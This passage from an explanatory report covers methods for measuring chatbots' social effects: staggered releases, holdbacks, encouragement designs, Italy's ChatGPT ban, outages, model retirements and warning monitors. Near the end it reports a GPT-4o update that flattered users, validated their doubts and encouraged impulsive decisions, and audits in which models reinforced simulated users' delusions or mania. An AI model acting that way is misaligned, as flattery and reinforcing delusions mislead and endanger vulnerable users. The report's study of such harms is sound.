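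Severe reactions could also be too rare for a trial to detect. Suppose a chatbot triggers a crisis in one user in 10,000. A trial with 981 participants would have only about a 9% chance of including one such person, but 100 million users would include 10,000. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues' panel of YouTube viewers had the same limitation. The published trials make it unlikely that chatbots have a large effect on the average adult's mood within a few weeks, but they provide almost no evidence about the risk of rare crises.

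### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that young Americans were losing ground in occupations that AI can do much of, such as software development and customer service. Their August 2026 update uses the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million workers. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The headline figure compares the two:

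1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

The 19% figure is the gap between young workers' employment in the exposed occupations and what it would have been if it had kept pace with the other occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier, and it opened because employers hired fewer young workers rather than firing more of them. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

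The comparison resembles Braghieri, Levy and Makarin's study of Facebook's launch, with occupations in place of colleges, except that Facebook reached colleges at different times and ChatGPT became available to every occupation on the same day. Anything else that affected the exposed occupations after November 2022 could therefore look like an effect of AI.

The main rival explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that interest rates affect overall employment but don't explain why young workers in jobs exposed to AI did so much worse. Their August update tests several explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. The intervals here are calculated from the published standard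 errors.

| Adjusted for | Difference in employment growth, ages 22–25, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 (−25.0 to −10.8) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (−25.8 to −9.8) |
| Working from home | −15.2 (−24.2 to −6.2) |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 (−19.5 to 1.3) |
| All three | −8.0 (−19.2 to 3.2) |

Interest rates explain almost none of the difference. Over-hiring is also a weak explanation, because the gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms. By late 2022, the exposed occupations had also returned to about their pre-pandemic position relative to the others, so the later decline was more than a correction.

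Education is a more serious problem, since adjusting for it halves the estimate. The adjustment is right if employers became less interested in new graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, but it removes part of AI's effect if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Orben and Przybylski's adjustments raised the same difficulty. The researchers found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests that education doesn't explain everything. With all three adjustments, the data are compatible with no effect and with one as large as the original estimate.

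### Why other studies find no break

Several other studies, including one by Martha Gimbel and colleagues (2025), have found no widespread decline in jobs exposed to AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) matched data on Danish workers' chatbot use with official records and found no effect on earnings or hours, with confidence intervals that ruled out average changes above 1%.

Much of this disagreement arises because the studies estimate different things. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the American payroll sample. If their employment in exposed jobs fell 19% behind and nobody else's changed, total employment in those jobs would fall behind by less than 2%. A study of all workers could easily miss that, just as an average over all teenagers and all screens can miss an effect on girls who use social media heavily. The Danish study's tight interval is strong evidence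 against a large early effect on the average worker in the occupations it covered, but not against a slowdown in hiring graduates in the United States.

Other disagreements are about facts. The gap is larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. Exposed and less exposed occupations were also already following different trends before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, which weakens the assumption that they would otherwise have changed in parallel.

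Interference could also exaggerate the gap. A group might start with 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If AI eliminates ten of the exposed jobs and all ten workers move to other jobs, the numbers become 90 and 110. The same formula then gives a gap of 18%, although only 10% of the exposed jobs disappeared and nobody is out of work. Facebook's trial of job listings had a similar problem. Interference probably isn't the main explanation for the gap, since less exposed jobs grew in every age group and did not grow fastest among the young.

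The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Young workers' employment fell mostly in occupations where people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude to do tasks for them, and not in those where they mainly use it to help with their own work. Interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young workers in some occupations, but the 19% measures a divergence and does not estimate how much of it AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also call their findings descriptive rather than causal.

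### How chatbots and agents differ from recommenders

Anyone can look up what YouTube recommends, but chatbot conversations are private, and each reply depends on everything the user has written so far. Researchers can still test chatbots with scripted users, but they have to guess what people would say as well as what they would click on. To measure what people actually see, they need volunteers to share their chat logs.

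Privacy also helps researchers. Users don't share a feed, so changing one person's chatbot doesn't directly change what her friends see. For outcomes such as mood, a trial that assigns individuals may therefore come closer to the full effect than a similar trial on Facebook. Researchers can also test their own chatbot, as Velez and colleagues did, whereas nobody outside Meta can run Facebook's algorithm. But such a chatbot lacks the months of history that a person may have with her usual one.

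People use chatbots for so many purposes that "chatbot use" is an even vaguer exposure than "screen time". An analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that practical guidance, looking for information and writing accounted for about three-quarters of use. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. A study of the average user therefore mostly covers people getting help with tasks, and its results may not apply to someone who talks to a chatbot every night about her marriage.

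AI systems also change faster than researchers can study them. The persuasion contest ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and used two versions of Claude and two of ChatGPT. Findings about why a system has an effect are likely to outlast findings about the effect's size. For example, the experiment that slowed the models down suggests that any system able to produce many claims quickly could be persuasive. Rapid change also makes the employment data harder to interpret. The gap for young workers could have grown because employers were slow to react to the AI of 2022 or because AI kept improving.

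AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending messages or making bookings, are harder to study because they can affect people who never use them. Suppose that 1,000 patients want 100 appointments at a clinic, and a trial gives half of them an agent that books quickly. If the agents secure 80 of the appointments, 16% of patients with an agent get one, compared with 4% of the others. The trial would show a large benefit. But if everyone had an agent, 10% would get an appointment, the same share as if nobody did. A survey of the agents' users would not measure the harm to everyone else.

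Finally, people who don't use AI are becoming harder to find. Surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite put adoption among American workers at close to 50%. Newcomers to more specialized products are still common, and 72% of the participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial had never used a companion chatbot. Researchers could still study what happens when such people start, which they can no longer easily do for social media. Comparisons between users and non-users will get worse as AI spreads, because the remaining non-users will be unusual and because AI will affect them too. A graduate who has never used ChatGPT may still fail to find a job because employers use it, so her experience is a poor guide to what would have happened without AI.

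## Releasing an AI system so that its effects can be measured

OpenAI released ChatGPT in almost every country on the same day in November 2022. Researchers studying its effects on students or workers therefore have no similar place that went without it for a few years, and have to use weaker comparisons. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026), for example, compares courses where students could easily hand their work to a chatbot with courses where they could not, before and after the release. If AI reduced learning by 10 points in the first group and by 4 points in the second, this comparison would show a drop of only 6 points, because it leaves out the 4 points that both groups lost.

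Once nearly everyone has an AI system, even a very large study can't provide the missing comparison with people who don't have it. A developer can preserve that comparison at modest cost, but only by planning for it before the release. The steps below use the example of a company about to launch a companion chatbot that remembers past conversations and often sends the first message. Critics expect it to make young adults lonelier.

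### Before the release

The first step is to write down the estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated. For an AI companion that might cause loneliness, this could be the change in average loneliness among 18- to 25-year-olds in a town one year after the companion becomes available there, compared with the change in towns that don't have it yet. This is more specific than asking whether the companion causes loneliness, and it includes young people who never use the companion but whose friends do. The company or regulator should also state the smallest effect that would change its decision, because the sample size depends on it.

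Researchers then need baseline measures from every town, preferably from more than one survey, so they can see whether loneliness was already rising faster in some places. They can't collect these later, because people don't accurately remember how lonely they were two years ago.

The next step is to register the outcomes publicly, including some that don't depend on whether people like the product. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) measured the effect of giving customer service staff access to an AI assistant in a field experiment at Alibaba. Customers' average rating rose by 1.2% and the dissatisfaction rate fell by 3.4%, but a measure of whether the staff had solved the problem hardly changed. If Alibaba had been free to choose an outcome afterward, it could have reported either better service or no effect.

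Finally, the developer should keep a working copy of the exact version it releases. OpenAI repeatedly revised GPT-4o while people were using it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the most recent fixed version OpenAI offers to outside developers dates from November 2024, and that OpenAI withdrew access to the later one in February 2026. Outsiders therefore can't test whether the GPT-4o that many users became attached to in 2025 encouraged dependence more than other models do.

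### Choosing who gets it first

Many companies already release products in stages, but they usually choose the order for commercial reasons. Facebook admitted selective colleges first, so Braghieri, Levy and Makarin had to work hard to show that those colleges were not already following a different trend. Choosing the order at random makes a difference-in-differences comparison like theirs much more trustworthy.

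The number of places matters more than the number of people. Suppose researchers can survey 20,000 young adults, and loneliness has a correlation of 0.01 between people in the same town. If they survey 1,000 people in each of 20 towns, the smallest effect they can reliably detect is about 0.13 standard deviations. If they survey 100 people in each of 200 towns, it is about 0.06.

The groups should also be large enough that most of the effects people have on one another occur within a group. That could mean towns or universities for the companion, whole workplaces for a coding assistant, and whole clinics for agents that compete for appointments.

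A staggered release can only measure effects that appear before the last places get the product. To measure slower effects, the company can keep a holdback group, as Twitter did when it introduced its ranked feed. If the companion would otherwise have 100 million users, withholding it from a random 1% would create a holdback group of a million people, enough to study rare harms. Suppose 100 people in a million would have a severe crisis in a given year without the companion, and the companion doubles that number. Researchers would find about 100 crises in the holdback group and 200 among a million people offered the companion. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 30.

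The company could not count these crises from its own chat logs, because there are no logs for people without the companion. It would need health records or surveys that cover both groups in the same way. Companies could easily overlook this, because their tests of new features mostly measure what people do inside the product. A holdback group also has the weaknesses of other trials on individuals, because its members may use a rival companion and their friends may use the one being withheld.

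### Encouraging use when nobody can assign it

Developers can seldom make people use a product, and outside researchers have even less control. They can, however, randomize something that makes use more likely, such as a free subscription, a training session or a reminder. This is called an encouragement design. Comparing users with non-users would be a mistake, because people who choose a companion may already be lonelier. Researchers instead compare everyone they encouraged with everyone they did not, and then calculate:

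effect on those moved to use = difference in outcome / difference in use

Allcott and colleagues made the same adjustment for people who used Facebook after being paid to stay away. Their payment changed use by 87 percentage points, but most encouragements are much weaker.

Suppose the companion makes its users 0.10 SD lonelier, and a free subscription raises the share of people using it from 30% to 50%. Only a fifth of the group has changed its behavior, so the group's average loneliness rises by 0.02 SD. Dividing 0.02 by 0.20 recovers the 0.10 SD effect, but detecting a difference of 0.02 SD requires 25 times as many people as detecting one of 0.10 SD.

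| Rise in use | Difference between groups | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 0.10 SD | 1,570 |
| 80 points | 0.08 SD | 2,450 |
| 50 points | 0.05 SD | 6,270 |
| 20 points | 0.02 SD | 39,200 |

Strengthening the encouragement can therefore be much cheaper than recruiting more people. If the companion has a waiting list, a lottery for early access might raise use by 80 points, because everyone on the list already wants the product.

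The formula also requires that the encouragement affect loneliness only through use of the companion. A subscription that came with a weekly call from a researcher would violate this requirement, because the call itself could reduce loneliness. The companion must also not affect people who don't use it, because dividing by the change in use would attribute any effect on them to the users. Researchers who randomize whole towns because they expect such effects should report the average effect per town without dividing it by the change in use.

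Even when these conditions hold, the result applies only to people who used the companion because they were encouraged to. The heaviest users, whom critics worry about most, would probably have used it anyway. To study them, researchers could encourage a randomly chosen group of heavy users to cut down.

Researchers also have to measure whether people used the AI, not assume that they followed instructions. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) randomly allowed some students to use AI while studying and forbade others to. It measured their use partly through ChatGPT accounts that the researchers provided. About a week later, all the students took a test and wrote an essay without AI, which helps distinguish what they learned from what the chatbot did for them.

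### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

If a developer releases a system without this planning, researchers have to wait for something to interrupt access to it. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for most of April over privacy concerns, while neighboring countries still had access.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used public records from the code-hosting site GitHub to compare more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France. For two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian developers who listed an employer or other organization were about 50% less likely to release a finished version of their software. The study's other measures of output did not change significantly.

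A year later the same economists replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 developers and added Spain to the comparison. In this study, less experienced Italian developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, perhaps because they no longer spent time correcting ChatGPT's mistakes. Experienced developers' total output did not change systematically.

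The first paper suggests that the ban hurt productivity and the second that it helped beginners, but both could be correct because they measured different things in different groups. The later paper had data from only four working days before the Easter holiday, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers counted. Developers could also get around the ban or use other AI tools. Without knowing how many stopped using ChatGPT, nobody can divide the ban's measured effect by the difference in use to find the effect on a user.

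*Beyond Code* (2025) improved on this design by following developers in Italy, France and Portugal before the ban, during it and after Italy lifted it. A short-term effect of losing ChatGPT should disappear when access returns, which provides a second test.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that Italy's ban on ChatGPT also made financial analysts' forecasts less accurate. The ban's negative effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more AI-assisted, which makes it less likely that something else in Italy caused them. But a ban of a few weeks can't show whether years of using ChatGPT make analysts worse at their jobs.

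### Outages

Outages are shorter than bans, but they happen more often and take users by surprise. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found that stock trading fell when ChatGPT stopped working. Trading on the New York Stock Exchange fell by about 6% across eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to Singapore Management University, where Cheng teaches. This is good evidence that investors were already relying on ChatGPT, which many might not have admitted in a survey.

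ChatGPT may fail when demand is unusually high, such as on days with important news, when trading would be unusual anyway. A study of outages could then mistake the effect of the news for the effect of losing ChatGPT. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* found that trading by individual investors fell 5.6% during outages. The result held when days with company news or major economic announcements were excluded, and a placebo test found no significant effect.

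Outages are best for studying behavior that changes within minutes or hours. They could show whether a workplace can function without its AI system, or whether calls to a crisis line rise when a popular AI companion goes offline. They are less useful for studying slow effects, such as loneliness that develops over a year, because a few hours offline won't reverse them.

### Retiring a popular model

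GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI removed the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it after users protested, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. In the week after the launch, 27% of posts on a large ChatGPT forum were complaints about the new model or the loss of the old one, and at least 30% of those complaints involved emotional engagement, according to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026).

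*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 such events across several companies, including shutdowns, new restrictions and changes of model. It used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before an event and compares it with what happened afterwards. The data were seven million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after, with forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as controls. The odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%. The odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, with a 95% interval from about −1% to 25%.

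These figures describe posts, so they may reflect a change in who was posting. Suppose that 100 of a forum's 1,000 daily posts express anxiety. If contented users write 82 fewer posts after an update, the odds that a post expresses anxiety rise by 10% even though nobody has become more anxious. The researchers also included most events only if users had a documented negative reaction, so the average probably overstates the effect of a typical change. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026), which matched reviews of Character.AI to versions of the app, has a limitation similar to the first because it did not follow individual users.

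Even a perfect study of an AI companion's retirement would measure the effect of losing the companion, not the effect of having had it. Distress after the loss may be a sign of dependence, but people also grieve for things that were good for them. Researchers would have to follow former users for months to see whether they ended up better or worse off than similar people who kept the companion.

Developers could learn much more by retiring a model for one random batch of users at a time. They could also randomize how they retire it. Do and colleagues found larger immediate rises in expressions of loneliness when companies offered no help with the transition, such as a way to save old conversations, but the 19 events they studied differed in many other ways. A company could test whether such help makes a difference by offering it to a random half of users first.

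Some restrictions create a usable comparison without random assignment. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in late 2025, a change that Do and colleagues describe. This created an age cutoff like the one in Australia's ban, and researchers could use it in the same way if they can find out users' real ages.

### What each design can reach

| Design | Effects it could measure | What it would miss |
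|---|---|---|
| Encouraging individuals | Changes in users' mood, beliefs or skills | Harm to people who don't use the system |
| Long-run holdback | Slow effects of one product, and rare crises if outside records cover both groups | Effects through friends, colleagues or competitors |
| Staggering schools, workplaces or towns | Loneliness across a school, or hiring by local firms | Changes in national politics or media |
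| Staggering countries | Effects on a national election or labor market | Small effects, because countries are few and differ greatly |
| Bans | Effects that appear while the ban lasts | Effects on people who get around it |
| Outages | What people do within minutes or hours | Anything that builds up slowly |
| Retirements | Distress at losing a system | Harm from having used it |

None of these designs can isolate an effect that reaches every country at once. Suppose websites stop publishing free articles because their readers ask chatbots instead. A town without chatbots would lose the articles too, so comparing it with other towns would show no harm. Researchers could study parts of the process, such as whether people who get a chatbot visit fewer websites, but they would have to estimate the total effect with a model.

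### Getting the data

To use any of these events, researchers need to know who had which version and when. Since October 2025, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act has let "vetted" researchers request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks such as threats to elections. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks the application and passes it to the company. Article 40 also lets independent researchers collect public data from the same platforms and search engines.

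The procedure has been slow. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied with a colleague for TikTok data relating to Romania's 2024 presidential election on the day the system opened, as they describe in *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). The Irish regulator rejected the application almost four months later for failing five of seven conditions, one of them because their proof of university employment was not in an official language of the authority making the decision. By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). No researcher had yet obtained access, according to an EU official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). That was nearly seven months after the system opened, and GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for a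 little over twice that long.

The law has only begun to reach AI chatbots. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). The new duties, including data access, apply to ChatGPT's search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). They should help researchers study which news sources ChatGPT gives to voters, but it is much less clear that they will help researchers study people who confide in it every night. Most companion apps are probably too small to be designated, since the threshold is 45 million users in the EU and Replika, one of the best known, reported a little over 30 million registered users worldwide in 2024.

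Outside the EU, researchers mostly depend on what companies choose to share. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how X withdrew its free research access in 2023 and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle a year later. A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers, according to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026).

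Better access would solve only part of the problem. Condom-Tibau and colleagues distinguish the difficulty of observing a platform from the difficulty of changing it, and Article 40 helps with observing it. The article doesn't require a company to run randomized experiments, although researchers could request the results of tests the company has already run.

Researchers can also get data directly from users. Stray and colleagues built a browser extension that put a survey question in participants' feeds every week and recorded 196 million posts and comments they saw. A similar extension could record chatbot conversations and ask people how they feel afterward, but it would miss conversations in phone apps.

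Researchers can also ask people to download their chat histories and donate them. These logs can go back to before a study began, so they can partly make up for missing baseline records of use, though not of mood. People may delete their most troubling conversations before donating, and the logs may contain other people's secrets. Donated logs are most useful in an encouragement design, where researchers can use them to measure how much the encouragement changed behavior.

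### Cost, ethics, secrecy and open models

Companies will object that a staggered release loses them revenue while their rivals launch everywhere. This is a serious problem for a small developer, but a regulator could reduce the disadvantage by applying the same rule to every company. Running the experiment adds less cost than it seems to, since large platforms already run randomized tests routinely for commercial purposes. Most of the added cost comes from surveying people, which is hard to justify for a spelling checker but not for an AI companion aimed at millions of lonely people.

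Withholding a useful product can be unethical, but when nobody knows whether the product does more good than harm, a lottery for early access is at least as fair as serving the richest markets first. The company can also end the holdback early if a large benefit becomes clear. Encouragement designs risk harming people who would otherwise not have used the product, so researchers should get consent, leave out people in crisis and decide beforehand what results would stop the trial. A staggered release raises this concern less, because it exposes fewer people at first than an ordinary launch would.

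Companies already experiment on these relationships for their own reasons. The companion app Chai tried hiding chat history older than 14 days, and users objected that they went back to older conversations to continue them.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection, because outsiders don't need the model's code or training data. For a staggered release, they mainly need a list of places and dates, which a regulator could hold until the study ends. Independent researchers should collect the outcome data, so that the company can't stop the study if it dislikes the results, as Meta allegedly did with Project Mercury.

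Open-weight models are the hardest case because anyone can download and run them, so the developer can't stagger access, keep a holdback group or retire the model. Researchers can still randomly choose who gets help using the model, such as a suitable computer or a ready-made app, without needing the developer's permission. A sudden release can also serve as a natural experiment. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) used the unexpected leak of an image-generating model, at a time when China had no domestic providers of generative AI and access to foreign ones was restricted. Artists and buyers could not have adjusted to the leak in advance, so sales records from before it can serve as the baseline.

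## Early warnings: what can be detected before causation is settled

Even a carefully staggered release takes a year or more to show whether a product is harmful, and millions of people may be using it by then. A warning can come sooner because it is a weaker claim than an attribution. It means only that the harm is likely and serious enough to justify acting before anyone knows for sure. A warning can be worth giving even if it turns out to be wrong. A monitor's value depends on how many real harms it catches, how early it catches them, and how many false alarms it raises.

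### What Facebook's staff knew

Facebook's employees noticed possible harms years before outsiders could measure them. In 2016 Monica Lee, a sociologist at the company, found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups on the site. Her presentation stated that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) made these findings public four years later.

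The 64% is the share of joins to extremist groups that came through suggestions, and some of those people would have found the groups anyway. The figure is also given without the equivalent share for other kinds of groups. If suggestions produced 64% of joins to gardening groups too, the recommender did not favor extremist groups in particular, although it was still sending people to them. That alone was a good reason to stop suggesting those groups, and users would have lost very little.

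In 2018, an internal team gave senior executives a broader warning that the algorithms would feed users more and more divisive content if nobody intervened. Horwitz and Seetharaman report that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and his colleagues largely shelved the research. One surviving proposal reduced the influence of hyperactive users, who were far more partisan than average, but Zuckerberg cut its strength by 80%. An outsider could have used a test account to record which groups Facebook suggested. But most of the German groups were private or secret, and only Facebook knew how people had joined them.

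The second warning followed Facebook's January 2018 ranking change, which rewarded comments and reshares. That summer many users told Facebook's data scientists that their feeds had got worse. In the fall Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained by email that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest. By April 2019 Facebook's researchers had heard similar complaints from political parties in several countries. Drawing on leaked documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative.

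These witnesses had their own motives. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a nasty campaign may prefer to blame an algorithm for it. But parties in different countries described the same kind of harm, one that experiments on individual users can't detect. Facebook tested a remedy, which was to give less weight to predicted reshares further down the chain. This reduced false content about civic issues and health, and the company adopted the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it if that would materially reduce engagement.

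Outsiders could see some of the effects but could not identify the cause. Insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the Catalan independence clashes of fall 2017, but the clashes could explain the rise as easily as Facebook's 2018 ranking change. American researchers noticed a shift in engagement with party posts in late 2018. They could not determine the cause without seeing the algorithm, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*.

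### Instagram's research on teenage girls

The third warning is the best known and the easiest to misread. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) made public a 2019 slide on which Instagram's researchers wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The researchers had asked only girls who already reported problems with body image. According to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, there were fewer than 150 of them across six countries. The sample wasn't representative, but even if it had been, the 95% confidence interval around one in three would run from about 25% to 40% with 150 respondents.

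Facebook's head of research gave the rest of the answers in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021). Among the same girls, 22% thought Instagram had made their body image problems better and 45.5% thought it had made no difference. Among girls who had felt lonely, 51% said Instagram had helped and 13% said it had made things worse.

Facebook surveyed 50,590 Instagram users in ten countries about social comparison, according to *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms*. A larger sample would not have fixed the main problem, which is that a girl can't observe how she would have felt without Instagram, so she can only guess how it affected her.

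Users' guesses about what harms them can point to the wrong cause. Teenagers told Facebook in focus groups that "like" counts made them anxious, but when the company hid the counts in a trial called Project Daisy, well-being did not measurably change. Executives launched the option to hide the counts anyway in 2021, after arguing to Zuckerberg that the press and parents would welcome it. The teenagers' warning was still useful because it gave Facebook a plausible theory to test, and the result kept people from treating that theory as fact.

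Top executives had reviewed the research on girls, and a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited it. When two senators asked for the company's studies in August 2021, Facebook replied with a six-page letter that did not include them. Before the leak a month later, an outsider could have known that some girls blamed Instagram, but not that Facebook's staff took the complaint seriously.

### Where warnings come from

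Users and clinicians often notice a new problem first. Angela Guarda, who directs the eating-disorders program at Johns Hopkins Hospital, told Wells and colleagues that social media plays a role in the disorders of about half her patients. A clinician can describe in detail how an app figures in a patient's illness, but she rarely meets the users who are well, so she can't tell whether they see the same posts.

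Within days, a company can compare its internal measures before and after a release, or between random groups of users. This is the fastest signal, but it covers only what the company has chosen to measure.

Small trials are more useful when they recruit the people most likely to suffer harm. Suppose a chatbot makes a vulnerable tenth of its users 0.4 SD lonelier and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.04 SD, and a trial drawn from all users would need about 9,800 people per group to detect it reliably, while a trial of vulnerable users would need about 100 per group. To avoid exposing them to extra risk, researchers can test a safer version or a break from the product. Even these trials will miss very rare harms. *Recommendations on recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions* points out that combining trials could reveal them, but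 only if researchers record harms consistently.

Exposure audits can start as soon as a product is available. The research organization Transluce published a large one in August 2026, with more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and simulated users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36% of conversations, compared with 69 to 82% for older ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult, so these are not the rates that real users encounter. But the audit shows that developers can greatly reduce the behavior, which makes it harder to defend a model with a high rate.

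An audit can also test whether a safeguard works, and a company can fix one that fails before anyone has estimated how many children the failure harmed. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Common Sense Media, a child safety group, found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas. The same month, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) described failures in a system meant to warn families.

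Population indicators, such as suicide rates, are the slowest and least sensitive signal. In the earlier example of 100 million chatbot users, about 14,000 would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. That total would typically change by about 120 from year to year by chance, so 100 additional deaths could not be detected from it.

### How drug regulators detect a signal

Drug regulators have the same difficulty with reports from doctors and patients, because many side effects go unreported and nobody knows what share. They get around it by comparing the reports about one drug with the reports about others. If an unusually large share of one drug's reports mention liver damage, the drug deserves a closer look.

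The usual measure is the reporting odds ratio. The table applies it to an invented registry of complaints about chatbots.

| | Reports of delusions | All other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| One companion app | 30 | 970 |
| All other chatbots | 100 | 9,900 |

reporting odds ratio = (30 / 970) / (100 / 9,900) ≈ 3.1

The 95% interval runs from about 2.0 to 4.6. Under a common rule, a combination of product and problem counts as a signal if there are at least three reports and the whole interval lies above 1, so this app would qualify. The result could arise because the app attracts people who are already prone to delusions, or because its users are more willing to report them, so it does not mean that the app triples anyone's risk.

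Publicity can distort the ratio in either direction. Suppose a newspaper covers one user's breakdown, and 60 more people then report delusions they had the year before. The ratio jumps to 9.2, although the app has not changed. If 2,000 users instead complain about a price rise, the ratio falls to 1 and the signal disappears. To detect such distortion, analysts can look separately at reports that arrived before the story. They can also check whether reports of an unrelated problem, such as headaches, rose at the same time.

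### Why most alarms will be false

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms when real harms are uncommon. If 5 of 100 suspected harms are real, a monitor that catches 80% of the real ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will raise about 4 correct alarms and 9 or 10 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 real harms | 4 | 1 |
| 95 suspicions that are wrong | 9 or 10 | 85 or 86 |

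Only about 30% of the alarms are true, so a regulator that banned every flagged product would ban about two harmless products for each harmful one. Ignoring the monitor because most of its alarms are false would mean missing four out of five real harms.

A second check helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. An equally accurate audit of the 13 or 14 flagged products would confirm about three of the real harms and one of the false ones, so more than three-quarters of the remaining alarms would be true. But the two checks together would miss nearly two of the five real harms, instead of one, so it is sensible to keep weak signals on file even after they fail a second check.

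### The ChatGPT update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. The update also validated users' doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had enough evidence to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

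Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model felt "slightly off", but the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company launched the update on the basis of these results and later called that the wrong decision. None of its evaluations before launch specifically measured flattery. The user trial was misleading, because a more flattering model was likely to score better. One suspected cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

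OpenAI withdrew the update before anyone had shown that it caused harm. The company could act on weak evidence because an older model was ready and users lost little by going back to it. OpenAI also promised to block future launches over qualitative concerns, even when its trials looked good.

The rollback undid an update that had made GPT-4o worse, but it did not make the model safe. In 2026, Transluce tested a version of GPT-4o that was still available to developers, and the model reinforced delusions or mania in most of the simulated crises. It may have behaved differently inside ChatGPT. A company that compares each version only with the previous one can miss a problem that both share.

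### What OpenAI's distress counts mean

In spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence operations but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. That October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of these signs. The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users, as does the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

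| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These are counts of people who showed signs of distress. Like the chat logs in the lawsuits against OpenAI, they can't show whether ChatGPT helps or harms such people on average.

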